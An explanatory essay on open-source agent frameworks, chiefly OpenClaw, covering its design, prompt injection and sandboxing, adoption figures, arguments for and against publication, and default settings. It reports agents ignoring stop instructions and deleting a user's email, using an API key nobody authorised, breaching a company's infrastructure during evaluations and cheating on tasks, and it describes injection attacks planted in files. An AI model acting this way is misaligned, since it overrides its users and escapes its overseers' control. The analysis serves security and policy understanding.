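# Releasing open-source AI agent frameworks with deep access to a user's computer: arguments, incidents and release practice

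## What an open-source agent framework is and how OpenClaw grew

An agent framework is a program that surrounds a language model and gives it tools, memory and permission to act. A language model alone takes in and produces text, but a framework lets it run commands, open files, operate a web browser and send messages from its user's accounts. Some writers call the framework a harness or a wrapper. Several of the most capable frameworks are open source, meaning their authors publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It is free and runs on the user's own machine, and people talk to it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

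The developer of such a program first has to decide whether to publish it at all, then how much it may do when first installed, how fixes will reach copies already running, and who will check add-ons written by strangers. Each decision depends on what the software does between receiving a user's message and changing a file.

### One request from start to finish

For example, a small business owner might have a folder of scanned invoices with meaningless file names. The owner can message the agent on Telegram from a train and ask it to rename each file by date and supplier.

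The message goes first to the gateway, the OpenClaw process on the user's machine that connects chat apps, the model and the tools. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single long-running gateway per computer, which holds all the chat connections. Desktop programs and a browser control page connect to the same process. Other devices can also connect, and a connected phone can give the agent access to its camera, screen recording and location. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, on most chat channels the gateway replies to an unknown sender with a pairing code and does not act on the request.

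Next the framework puts together the text that the model will read. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this text is built from a base prompt, a prompt about skills, background files and settings for that run. A skill is an add-on folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a task. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into a label that helps the agent find it, plain-language instructions, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. OpenClaw comes with dozens of skills, and users can install more from ClawHub, its public registry. The background files include the agent's memory. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from early 2026, lists separate files for facts about the user, rules of behaviour and notes on tools, all editable by both the user and the agent.

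The framework then sends the text to a model. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so the user connects an account with a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or runs a model locally. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model sends back either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request for the framework to do something. For the invoices, the first tool call would probably be to list the files in the folder. The framework checks that the request has the right form, runs it on the computer, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model now has the file names, and its next tool call is to read the first invoice. The framework returns the text, and the process repeats through the folder until the model sends a tool call to rename the files.

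The loop usually ends when the model answers with text and doesn't call another tool. The framework sends that text to Telegram and saves a record of the run. Processing a dozen invoices might take four passes through the loop or thirty, depending on how many files the model handles in one command. Unless the model runs locally, the framework also sends the contents of each invoice the model reads to the model's provider.

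A schedule or an incoming email can start the loop, so a person doesn't have to. The loop can also run for a long time, because OpenClaw by default allows a model up to 48 hours for one attempt.

During a long run, a conversation can outgrow what a model can take in at once. The framework then replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Simon Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, reproduces a user's account of how this went wrong in February 2026. The user, Summer Yue, had told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until told. The agent began deleting mail anyway. Yue sent it several messages to stop, which had no effect, and then ran to the computer. Yue attributed the failure to compaction, which the large inbox had triggered, and said the summary had left out the instruction. This explanation fits the design, because the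 model can follow only the instructions that the framework includes in its input.

### What the framework adds to the model

Renaming invoices requires permission to read and rename files in one folder, but OpenClaw can have much broader access. On 1 February 2026 Willison asked a running copy to list its tools. It could read, write and edit files, run shell commands, manage programs already running, search the web, fetch pages and control a browser. The shell is a text interface that can start almost any program on the machine, so permission to use it gives the agent most other permissions too. If the user has logged in to a bank or a shop in a browser the agent controls, the agent can use those logins as well. Passwords and API keys (strings that let a program use a paid online service) are often stored in files that any program running under the user's account can read. A connected chat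 account lets the agent write to other people as the user. The January 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) stated that the assistant could run arbitrary commands and send messages to anyone, and that there was no "perfectly secure" setup.

The model makes all the choices, but the program around it also matters, as one story about an early version of the agent illustrates. *OpenClaw*, by the newsletter writer theaibridges, retells Steinberger's account of accidentally sending a voice message to that version, which he had built to handle text and images. The agent inspected the file, worked out the audio format, converted it with a program already on the machine, found an OpenAI key among the computer's settings and used the key to send the recording to a transcription service. It then answered the message. This is a creator's anecdote at second hand, so it can only illustrate the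 point. The model supplied the knowledge of audio formats and would have given good advice about converting the file in a chat window, but it could carry out the work here because the framework and the machine provided the file, the shell and the key.

Nobody had told the agent to use that key, either. It used what it could access, which makes such an agent useful but also makes its behaviour hard to list in advance.

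The marginal risk of releasing a framework is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. A framework gives the model it calls connections, standing permissions and the ability to keep working while the user is away, but little new knowledge. A free framework makes these capabilities available to anyone who can install it. How much of this was new is debatable, and the answer changes over time. By 25 February 2026, as Willison noted, Anthropic had introduced a way to control its coding agent Claude Code from a phone and scheduled tasks in a sister product, both of which had been selling points of OpenClaw.

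### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Suppose one of the invoices comes from a supplier the user has never met and contains a sentence meant for AI software. The framework reads the file and passes the text to the model. If the model mistakes the sentence for a request from its user, its next tool call may have nothing to do with renaming. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a web page, message or file as an instruction from its user. Whoever wrote the sentence needs no password and no way to message the agent, as long as the agent reads it.

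Programs can prevent older kinds of injection by separating commands from data. For example, a program can send a database its command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model receives the user's request, the framework's rules and a supplier's invoice as a single sequence of text, and whether it acts on a passage depends on its training. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes how the framework puts markers around outside content and removes strings that some models would take for the start of a new speaker's turn. These measures block particular tricks, but the markers are also text, so they work only if the model follows them.

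Training has helped a lot. OpenClaw's documentation cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rates exclude harm that the agent didn't hide. The rates are also per attempt, and if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them at 0.5% would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same documentation reports success rates above 80% against leading defences when human attackers adapt to the defence they face. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may do better, but they still read everything through one channel.

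The project therefore recommends limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. The main one is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. If the sandbox holds only the invoice folder, a successful injection can do little beyond damaging the invoices, or leaking them if the sandbox allows network access. OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default. Many early users isolated the agent more crudely, by buying a separate computer for it, and *Agents Unleashed* reported that Mac minis sold out.

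A trust boundary is the line between the people or data that software obeys and those it must check or refuse. OpenClaw puts one around each gateway. OpenClaw's *Security* (February 2026 edition) assumes one trusted operator per gateway and states that a gateway does not protect hostile users who share it from one another. Two people who distrust each other need two gateways with separate passwords and keys, ideally on separate machines or user accounts. The supplier is outside the boundary, but the supplier's text crosses it whenever the agent opens an invoice.

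Ordinary programming errors, by contrast, can be fixed. If the gateway's code fails to check who is connecting, for example, a programmer can correct it. The project then publishes a security advisory describing the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. Many vulnerabilities also receive a CVE, which is a public identifier, and a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The fix protects only users who install it.

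### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw 2.0

Developers were running models in a loop with tools before OpenClaw. In spring 2023 Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, an open-source program that fed GPT-4's output back to it so that it could pursue a goal over many steps. It was unreliable and often repeated itself without making progress, but it drew a huge audience, and O'Reilly credits it with proving that people wanted autonomous AI. Open-source coding agents such as Aider and OpenHands followed with the narrower job of editing and running code, where the model can use failed tests to detect mistakes. OpenClaw drew directly on this work. langcraft-flux's *The Agent Loop* shows that OpenClaw's engine wraps an existing agent toolkit, pi-agent-core, and adds the workspace, the tools and the delivery of replies.

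Steinberger's project began as a command-line relay for WhatsApp messages. Willison traced its names and their dates by running a script over the history of its front page on GitHub, where the developers keep the code. It was called Warelay on 24 November 2025 and became CLAWDIS, a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", on 3 December. By 19 December its description read "Personal AI Assistant". It was renamed Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" infringed its Claude trademark, and OpenClaw on 30 January.

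The project's descriptions, more than its names, show that it went from a message relay to an assistant in 25 days, and it was public throughout. Judging by this record, nobody looked at a finished agent framework with deep access and decided to release it, because the code was already public when it became one.

OpenClaw suddenly drew wide attention in late January, along with Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenClaw's traffic peaked at two million visitors in one week. In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and planned to hand the project to a foundation.

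By then OpenClaw also had a group of maintainers, who can accept changes to the project and publish releases. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) interviews seven of them, including an engineer at Red Hat and the head of a small company. They describe receiving thousands of proposed changes, many from AI agents working on a contributor's behalf. Some contributors submitted hundreds at once. A good share of the accepted first contributions came from people who are not developers. The maintainers increasingly use AI tools to review AI-written changes.

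OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. It simplified installation, partly by detecting ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions already on the computer, and let several people share a session. OpenClaw's announcement reports 933 contributors and more than 16,000 proposed changes. The project had previously shipped 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. It then released nothing for nearly seven weeks before version 2.0, which contained about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. Both the frequent releases and the size of this update make it harder to judge whether a given version is safe.

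### What the adoption figures count

Reports of OpenClaw's size mix several measures. A GitHub star is a bookmark that someone with an account can add with one click, without ever installing the software. Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) tracks these stars. A fork is a copy of the code under another account, and a commit is one recorded change to the code. Download counts can be an even less reliable measure of use. npm, the service through which most people install OpenClaw, counts every time its servers deliver the package. npm's *numeric precision matters* explained in 2014 that this includes deliveries to automated build servers, mirror sites and robots that download everything for analysis. Homebrew, an installer popular on Macs, keeps its own count, and Openclaw Newsletter printed the npm and Homebrew figures side by side in March 2026. In July, the announcement of the OpenClaw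 Foundation introduced another unit, the "claw".

| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | over 114,000 | stars (Willison) |
| Early February | over 145,000 | stars (Fortune) |
| 15 February | 196,000; 10,000; 600 | stars; commits; contributors (Willison) |
| March | 1.5 million a week | npm downloads (Openclaw Newsletter) |
| March | 4,425 in 30 days | Homebrew installs (Openclaw Newsletter) |
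| 19 May | 372,800; 77,300 | stars; forks (Star History) |
| July | 4.5 million a week | "new claws" (OpenClaw) |
| 26 August | 388,000; 81,000; over 80,000 | stars; forks; commits (GitHub) |

OpenClaw gained about 50,000 stars in the first half of February but only about 15,000 between mid-May and late August. Development sped up over roughly the same months, with commits rising from 10,000 in February to more than 80,000 in August. The star count alone is therefore misleading, because its growth slowed when the code was changing fastest.

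When adjusted to the same period, the two March figures differ by a factor of well over a thousand. Homebrew is a minor route for installing OpenClaw, so its figure undercounts users, and npm's figure overcounts them for the reasons npm gives. The claw figure is even harder to use as a count of people, because one person can run several agents and 4.5 million a week would come to more than 230 million in a year.

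None of these numbers measures active users. They also don't show what matters most for judging risk, which is how many copies are running, in which versions and with what permissions. Developers cannot easily know this if their software sends them no usage data, and the licence lets anyone run a modified copy that sends none.

### Other open frameworks

OpenClaw is the main case, but there are similar agents. Willison observed in February 2026 that "Claw" was becoming a general word for agents that run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps, and can both take instructions and schedule their own tasks. OpenClaw's nearest rival is Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026) reports that Hermes grew from 6,000 to 243,000 GitHub stars in six months, compared with about 389,000 for OpenClaw in September. That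 page is a machine-written summary of someone else's article, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

Two smaller projects, NanoClaw and ZeroClaw, made different choices about isolation. NanoClaw runs everything in containers, a common kind of sandbox, by default. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison, estimated its core at about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to read and understand. OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw* describes that project as a single program with built-in sandboxing that connects to over 30 messaging channels and over 70 model providers.

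These frameworks can all call the same models, so they all inherit the models' vulnerability to prompt injection. How much a successful injection can access depends on the framework, so OpenClaw's record on this point does not necessarily apply to the others.

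## Whether to publish the code: arguments for and against

OpenClaw's code was public before it became an agent framework, but a developer with a similar private program or a company with an internal tool can still choose whether to release it. An open project can also hold back a new feature. Most of the arguments they will encounter come from the 2026 dispute over OpenClaw and an older dispute about publishing AI models.

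### The case for publishing

The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now looks after the project, argues that users should own and control their agents. When OpenClaw announced the foundation in July 2026, it described today's AI as "locked in someone else's cloud, answering to someone else's interests" and offered the slogan "Your agent, your machine, your rules." A personal agent may hold its owner's messages, passwords and notes on daily habits, so it matters who can change the program and where it sends what it reads. An owner with the source code can check both, and can keep running the program if its makers lose interest.

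This ownership is usually partial. Most people connect OpenClaw to a model run by a company, which receives all the data the model processes and can retire the model at any time. Anyone who wants to run the whole agent on their own hardware also needs an open model. Nvidia promotes this setup with NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's own open models.

Inspecting the code is also hard, because few people can read a program as large as OpenClaw. NanoClaw is much smaller, which is part of its appeal. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap between access and scrutiny in AI models. It concludes that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, makes some kinds of transparency possible but does not guarantee that anyone will provide it.

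Still, most users don't need to read the code themselves if competent strangers do, and Steinberger's argument depends on those strangers. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog from spring 2026, he answered critics of the program's security with the line "Open is how we get to safe at all." He conceded that nothing that runs tools, holds credentials and installs plugins is safe by default, but argued that being open made OpenClaw improve faster. Companies started using it in production, then sent people to fix it. Nvidia gave engineering time, Tencent added full-time maintainers for security, Atlassian worked on the handling of secrets, and OpenAI supplied a tool that looks for flaws. The team fixed authentication errors, sandbox escapes and mistakes in how the agent asks for approval, and by the end of April it had published hundreds of advisories. It also moved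 features out of the core into plugins, which leaves less code that every user has to trust.

I think this is good evidence that openness attracted help, and weaker evidence that a closed version would have been less safe.

The help came partly because OpenClaw was popular, and the company behind a popular closed product can pay for the same work. Users were also running the faulty code while outsiders looked for the faults. A programmer can correct these flaws, unlike prompt injection, which Steinberger has called an "industry-wide unsolved problem", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network*.

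Open code lets outsiders test a product and publish the results without asking permission. In February 2026, twenty researchers reported on two weeks of attacks against six OpenClaw agents, which had failed badly. Steinberger objected that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what an ordinary user gets. He had a point about the guardrails, but OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default. A reader who doubts either side can install the software and try both configurations, which is rarely possible with a company's internal agents.

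The foundation also wants to stop any one company from controlling personal AI. It calls OpenClaw "the Switzerland of AI", a neutral project to which every lab can connect its models, and promises to keep the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse. But Steinberger works for OpenAI and still makes the technical decisions, and OpenAI is a major donor. The licence offers better protection than the foundation's promise, because other developers could continue from a copy of the code if OpenAI steered the project badly.

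A free framework makes it easier to switch between models, but it doesn't increase the number of companies that can build the best ones. Kapoor and colleagues similarly concluded that open models may increase competition among applications but are unlikely to make the market for chips and computing less concentrated. They also expected openness to reduce monoculture, the dependence of many products on one component, because people would customise their copies. OpenClaw could instead increase monoculture. Microsoft has built Scout, its line of always-on workplace agents, on OpenClaw's technology, so a flaw in the shared code could affect Microsoft's customers as well as hobbyists.

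Early release can also teach people how agents fail before much depends on them. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this argument to Fortune, saying it was good that hobbyists encountered OpenClaw before large companies did (Goldman, 2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*). Shea-Blymyer also advised average users to stay away unless they wanted to become the subject of security research. The hobbyist period was short, since Microsoft had announced Scout by July.

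### The case against

The best-known critics in early 2026 were mostly advising users. Karpathy was at first delighted by Moltbook, the social network for agents. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his later verdict that it was "a dumpster fire" and that he did "not recommend that people run this stuff on their computers". He had tried it only in an isolated environment, and said that "even then I was scared". *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post from three weeks later, in which he was still wary of OpenClaw in particular but loved the concept. He objected to the state of that one program, and the alternative that interested him, NanoClaw, was also open source.

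In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called OpenClaw "basically a weaponized aerosol" and told anyone who cares about device security or data privacy not to use it. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel explained to him that operating systems normally keep applications apart and browsers stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that acts as the user can cross both barriers with the user's own permissions.

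Marcus had given a similar warning about Auto-GPT to the US Senate in May 2023. Auto-GPT faded within the year, and Marcus expected OpenClaw to last only slightly longer. OpenClaw has lasted much better than he expected, probably in large part because the models improved. Early agents' unreliability limited the harm they could do, and developers can no longer count on that limit.

Neither critic asked Steinberger to withdraw the code. An argument against publication must rest on something that publication changes, most clearly that nobody can take the code back afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues call the release of model weights irreversible, and the same is true of source code. A developer who finds a serious design fault can correct the official version but cannot switch off old copies. Withdrawing a widely used project could make things worse, because existing copies would keep running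 without fixes. Irreversibility is therefore mainly a reason to be careful before the first release, when no one depends on the program yet.

Anyone with the code can also remove its safety checks. Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security company Zafran, told Goldman that OpenClaw's only rule "is that it has no rules". Removing a check from a framework is easier than removing safety training from a model, which takes further training. But it also achieves less, because a model that refuses to help with a crime will usually still refuse inside an altered framework. A criminal therefore gains more from open weights than from open framework code. Honest users are a bigger worry here, since they may turn off approval requests just because they find them tiresome, whereas a closed product can leave out the option to turn them off.

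An OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord, a chat service, that the software was "far too dangerous" for anyone who didn't know how to use a command line. IBTimes UK reported the remark when OpenClaw had just passed 100,000 stars. By July the foundation's stated mission was to bring personal AI to everyone, and it celebrated users who had never written a line of code before OpenClaw. These positions are consistent only if the software had become much safer for beginners in about six months. Parts of it had, but prompt injection still had no fix.

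Withholding the code would not keep beginners away from agents, since they might use a company's agent instead, with limits that the company sets. But it would stop strangers from adding an easy-to-use interface to a dangerous program. In February 2026 the owner of AI.com advertised a secure version of OpenClaw that was "easy to use without any technical skills". Willison thought it looked like vaporware, since visitors could only reserve a name. If it had been real, OpenClaw's maintainers would have had no say over it under the MIT licence.

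Responsibility is also harder to assign. Kapoor and colleagues observe that people bring product-safety expectations to closed models, but that there are no settled norms for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user of an open one. A framework adds more parties, because the model, the gateway and a skill may come from three different sources. A closed product comes from an identifiable company, although that company may be slow to discover or admit what its agents have done.

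### Working through the marginal risk

Withholding a framework reduces harm only if people would have done something safer without it. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Ross McKerchar, chief information security officer of the security company Sophos, wrote that OpenClaw could run "safely" only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. But its rapid spread convinced him that people wanted such agents, and he warned that staff tend to ignore a ban that comes with no alternative.

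Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to structure this question. They wrote it for the deliberate misuse of open model weights, and it has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the release.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Give evidence of what the release adds.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
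6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Whether to publish the code depends on what the release is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University and Mozilla, repeats the advice to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

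They also judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgement dates from early 2024, long before agents could carry out the intrusions that AI companies reported in 2026. For fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models added considerable risk. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models let people with no skill make them, and victims had few defences.

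A stranger who wants to hijack an honest user's agent might be a criminal with modest resources who is after passwords. Such criminals could already use phishing and malicious software before OpenClaw. Closed assistants also existed, and Krebs on Security (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can manage an inbox or run programs too. OpenClaw differed in that it took the initiative and was most useful with complete access to its user's digital life.

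An agent weakens existing defences such as separation between applications, divided company networks and logins that need a second device. McKerchar explains that the agent is already logged in, so anyone who can get a message to it may in effect gain its permissions.

As evidence of added harm, McKerchar cites research that found more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, and malicious skills that had led to infections with password-stealing software. The exposure count doesn't show how many installations were broken into. The infections are better evidence, but neither finding includes a comparison with similar people who used a closed assistant or none.

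McKerchar thought most organisations with reasonably mature controls could block OpenClaw or confine it to a sandbox. A freelancer at home has no security team to do either. The largest uncertainties are how many copies are running and what their owners would have installed instead.

The result resembles the image example more than the software-flaw example. Skilled attackers could always write a loop around a model, so publishing OpenClaw helped them little. It was far more help to people who could not have built an agent, who are also the least able to protect one. The claim that the code adds little to models anyone can already call is therefore convincing for expert misuse, but not for accidents and hijacking among ordinary users.

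A framework also differs from model weights in ways that change the test. Kapoor and colleagues consider only intentional misuse, but an agent can delete its owner's email with no attacker involved, so accidents need their own analysis. Frameworks are also easier to reproduce. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million, while NanoClaw's core is about 4,000 lines of code. Keeping a framework private therefore delays others much less than keeping weights private. Code also changes after release, so a judgement about one version of OpenClaw may be too harsh or too lenient a month later. Finally, most copies depend on a model provider that can cut them off, although users can avoid this by running a local model.

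The marginal risk of publishing the code also depends on which closed products it is compared with, and these change over time. In November 2025, few closed products did what OpenClaw would soon do. By mid-2026 several did, which makes the marginal risk of continued publication look smaller. But some of those products, including Scout, exist because OpenClaw was open, so a developer who includes them in the baseline is partly comparing the release with its own consequences.

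Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot settle a release decision. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and covers only threats that someone has thought of. Few people assessing a WhatsApp relay in November 2025 would have foreseen the threat from Moltbook, a social network where one planted post might reach many agents at once.

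### Christiano's argument for sharing knowledge about agents

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that openness about agents could reduce the risks from AI as a whole. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR. He proposed publishing test tasks, results and frank discussion of what agents do well and badly, along with small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results.

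Christiano's reasoning was partly that language model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Such an agent breaks a task into steps that people can read, and a model's prediction of what humans would approve of informs every step. If the surrounding program improves, developers can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano thought this made the model less likely to learn to deceive its developers.

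Christiano also worried about what he called an overhang. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on models and far less on the programs around them. If that continued, a small later investment in agents could produce a sudden jump in ability. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, once the easy improvements had been made, though he accepted estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of preparation when AI is very powerful is worth at least two days now. If it is worth exactly two, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now, and if it is worth more, the speed-up is a net benefit.

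Lastly, he argued that sharing information about AI capabilities improves understanding more than it speeds up progress. Developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, and governments respond to capabilities they can see. People who build agents already know roughly what they can do, so public information mostly informs everyone else. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

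Readers disputed the safety claim in particular. They expected companies to train models directly on long tasks, with more of the reasoning happening inside the model, where nobody can read it. Later evidence partly supports them. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, in its own tests of its Astra model, had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. Christiano had also thought that agents might reach human-level usefulness before they showed any serious reward hacking (scoring well by cheating on a task). OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents did cheat in 2026.

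Another reply was that the answer depends on what people would have built anyway. Testing a dangerous design that others are about to try is different from inventing a better one. Christiano thought that general ideas of this kind tend to appear several times independently, and gave Auto-GPT as an example. If so, any single release matters less, which strengthens the case for publishing a framework.

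The argument gives only limited support for releasing OpenClaw. Christiano was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents and discouraged people from doing so as a safety strategy, so he was not recommending the release of a complete, easily installed one. The overhang has also shrunk, now that the largest AI companies invest heavily in agents. His point about public understanding has held up best. OpenClaw showed security teams and ordinary users what an agent with full access can do, which is why McKerchar called it a warning shot. People could have learned some of this from published test results at less risk, though the audience would probably have been much smaller.

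### How closed agents compare

Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer, and ask how well their defences work in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal evaluation, its agents had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later reported similar incidents of its own. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the companies' fuller reports mainly attributed the incidents to small operational mistakes, which had given the agents internet access, and to tasks so hard, or even impossible, that the agents cheated.

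In its September assessment, Anthropic described its models' actions as misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept working on the exercises, never tried to conceal evidence and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic thought this behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. But when its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

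The companies did not always disclose these incidents themselves. Outsiders exposed another OpenAI incident, which involved a wiki. OpenAI responded that it had considered the incident similar to others it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It then created a disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under it, from September. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

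Incident counts cannot show whether open or closed agents are safer. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's cases happened in the companies' own tests, while OpenClaw's failures mostly affect people using it at home or at work. The counts also depend on who chooses to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but this doesn't mean Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. METR could not rule out that companies had missed or withheld much more severe incidents. Similarly, OpenClaw's long public list of vulnerabilities doesn't prove that it is less safe than closed agents.

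A closed company has central records it can check. OpenAI could investigate past runs and notify the parties its models had affected, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers cannot see what happens on users' machines. But outsiders depend on the company to tell them what happened, and some safety researchers told Fortune that a voluntary framework would not be enough. Closing the framework also doesn't change the model. Someone who connects OpenClaw to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic gets that model's tendencies, usually with fewer people watching.

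### Options between open and closed

Kapoor and colleagues break a release into separate decisions: which assets to share, who may have them, for what purposes, and how access changes over time. This gives the developer of an agent framework at least four options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Form of release | Who can read the code | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
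| Open source | anyone | no |
| Staged release | a chosen group, later anyone | only while the group keeps it private |
| Hosted only | the company | yes |
| Restricted licence | anyone | on paper, from people who break the terms |
| Delayed features | anyone, for the published part | only the unpublished part |

In a staged release, a small group tests the framework before everyone else gets it. This suits programs whose worst failures appear only in real use, but it depends on the group not sharing the code. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, which was intended for approved researchers in 2023 but soon became available to practically anyone. A developer can avoid that risk by letting testers use the agent without giving them the source code. OpenClaw's release was staged by accident, because its difficult installation favoured people with some technical skill. Version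 2.0 made installation easier, which removed much of that barrier.

With hosted-only access, the company runs the gateway and customers connect to it. The company can fix a flaw for everyone at once and cut off an abusive customer, but it also holds everyone's keys in one place. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the database of Moltbook, a hosted service. The database contained private messages, users' email addresses and the keys of 1.5 million agents. Moltbook's creators patched the problem quickly once Wiz told them, and users didn't have to install anything. Users of a hosted service also give up most of the ownership that OpenClaw's supporters value.

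A developer can publish the code under a restricted licence that forbids certain uses, such as offering it to the public as a service without a security review, though it is then no longer open source in the usual sense. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for malicious people to ignore. The terms mainly bind law-abiding companies, which could be useful against careless resellers. They could also deter companies like Nvidia and Tencent, whose engineers did much of the repair work that Steinberger credits to openness.

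Delaying risky features may suit an agent framework best, because its tools are separate parts. A developer could publish the message handling and file tools first, and hold back unattended schedules or control of a logged-in browser until the sandbox is ready. But delay works only for features that are hard to rebuild. Shell access is among the most dangerous features, and it takes so little code that a user could add it in an afternoon.

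The developer can also publish findings about an agent before releasing its code. In August 2023 ARC Evals described its tests of agents based on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Christiano wanted the group to share considerably more eventually. A framework's author could likewise publish what the agent can do and how it fails while keeping the code private, then use the responses to decide which parts to release.

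## Choosing what the agent may do when first installed

A developer who publishes an agent framework chooses its default settings, which determine what the agent may do on a new user's computer. Users can change these settings, but someone who doesn't know a setting exists will keep whatever the developer picked. Permissive defaults let a beginner see the agent do something useful within minutes, while strict defaults may leave them with a chatbot that can't open a file. Colin Shea-Blymyer, the Georgetown researcher, told Fortune that there is a fundamental tension, because more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous.

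Four choices matter most. The table shows OpenClaw's defaults as of September 2026, shortly after version 2.0, with a stricter option for each.

| Choice | OpenClaw's default | A stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages count as commands | people the owner has approved | the owner alone |
| Where commands run | directly on the owner's computer | inside a sandbox |
| Which commands need approval | none | any command missing from a list, or every command |
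| Where to keep passwords and keys | unencrypted storage on the same computer | a password manager |

### Whose messages count as commands

By default, a stranger who receives a pairing code must wait for the owner's approval. The owner can instead keep a fixed list of approved people or open the agent to everyone. Requiring approval is almost no trouble if only the owner uses the agent. It would be unworkable for a shop that wants its agent to answer customers, because the owner would have to approve each one.

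According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools. If the owner approves a friend who wants to arrange a dinner, the friend can also ask the agent for the owner's tax records.

The list of approved people controls who can start the agent, but the model can still receive messages from others. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, the model also receives quoted replies and earlier messages from a chat by default, whoever wrote them. The owner can filter out messages from unapproved people, but then the agent can't summarise the whole discussion.

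### Whether the sandbox is on

OpenClaw's sandbox runs the agent's tools in containers, but the gateway runs outside them. At the end of January, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) already described the sandbox as optional and warned that it was not a perfect security boundary.

A great advantage of a sandbox is that it limits the damage from prompt injections and mistakes in the same way, so nobody needs to work out why the agent is doing something.

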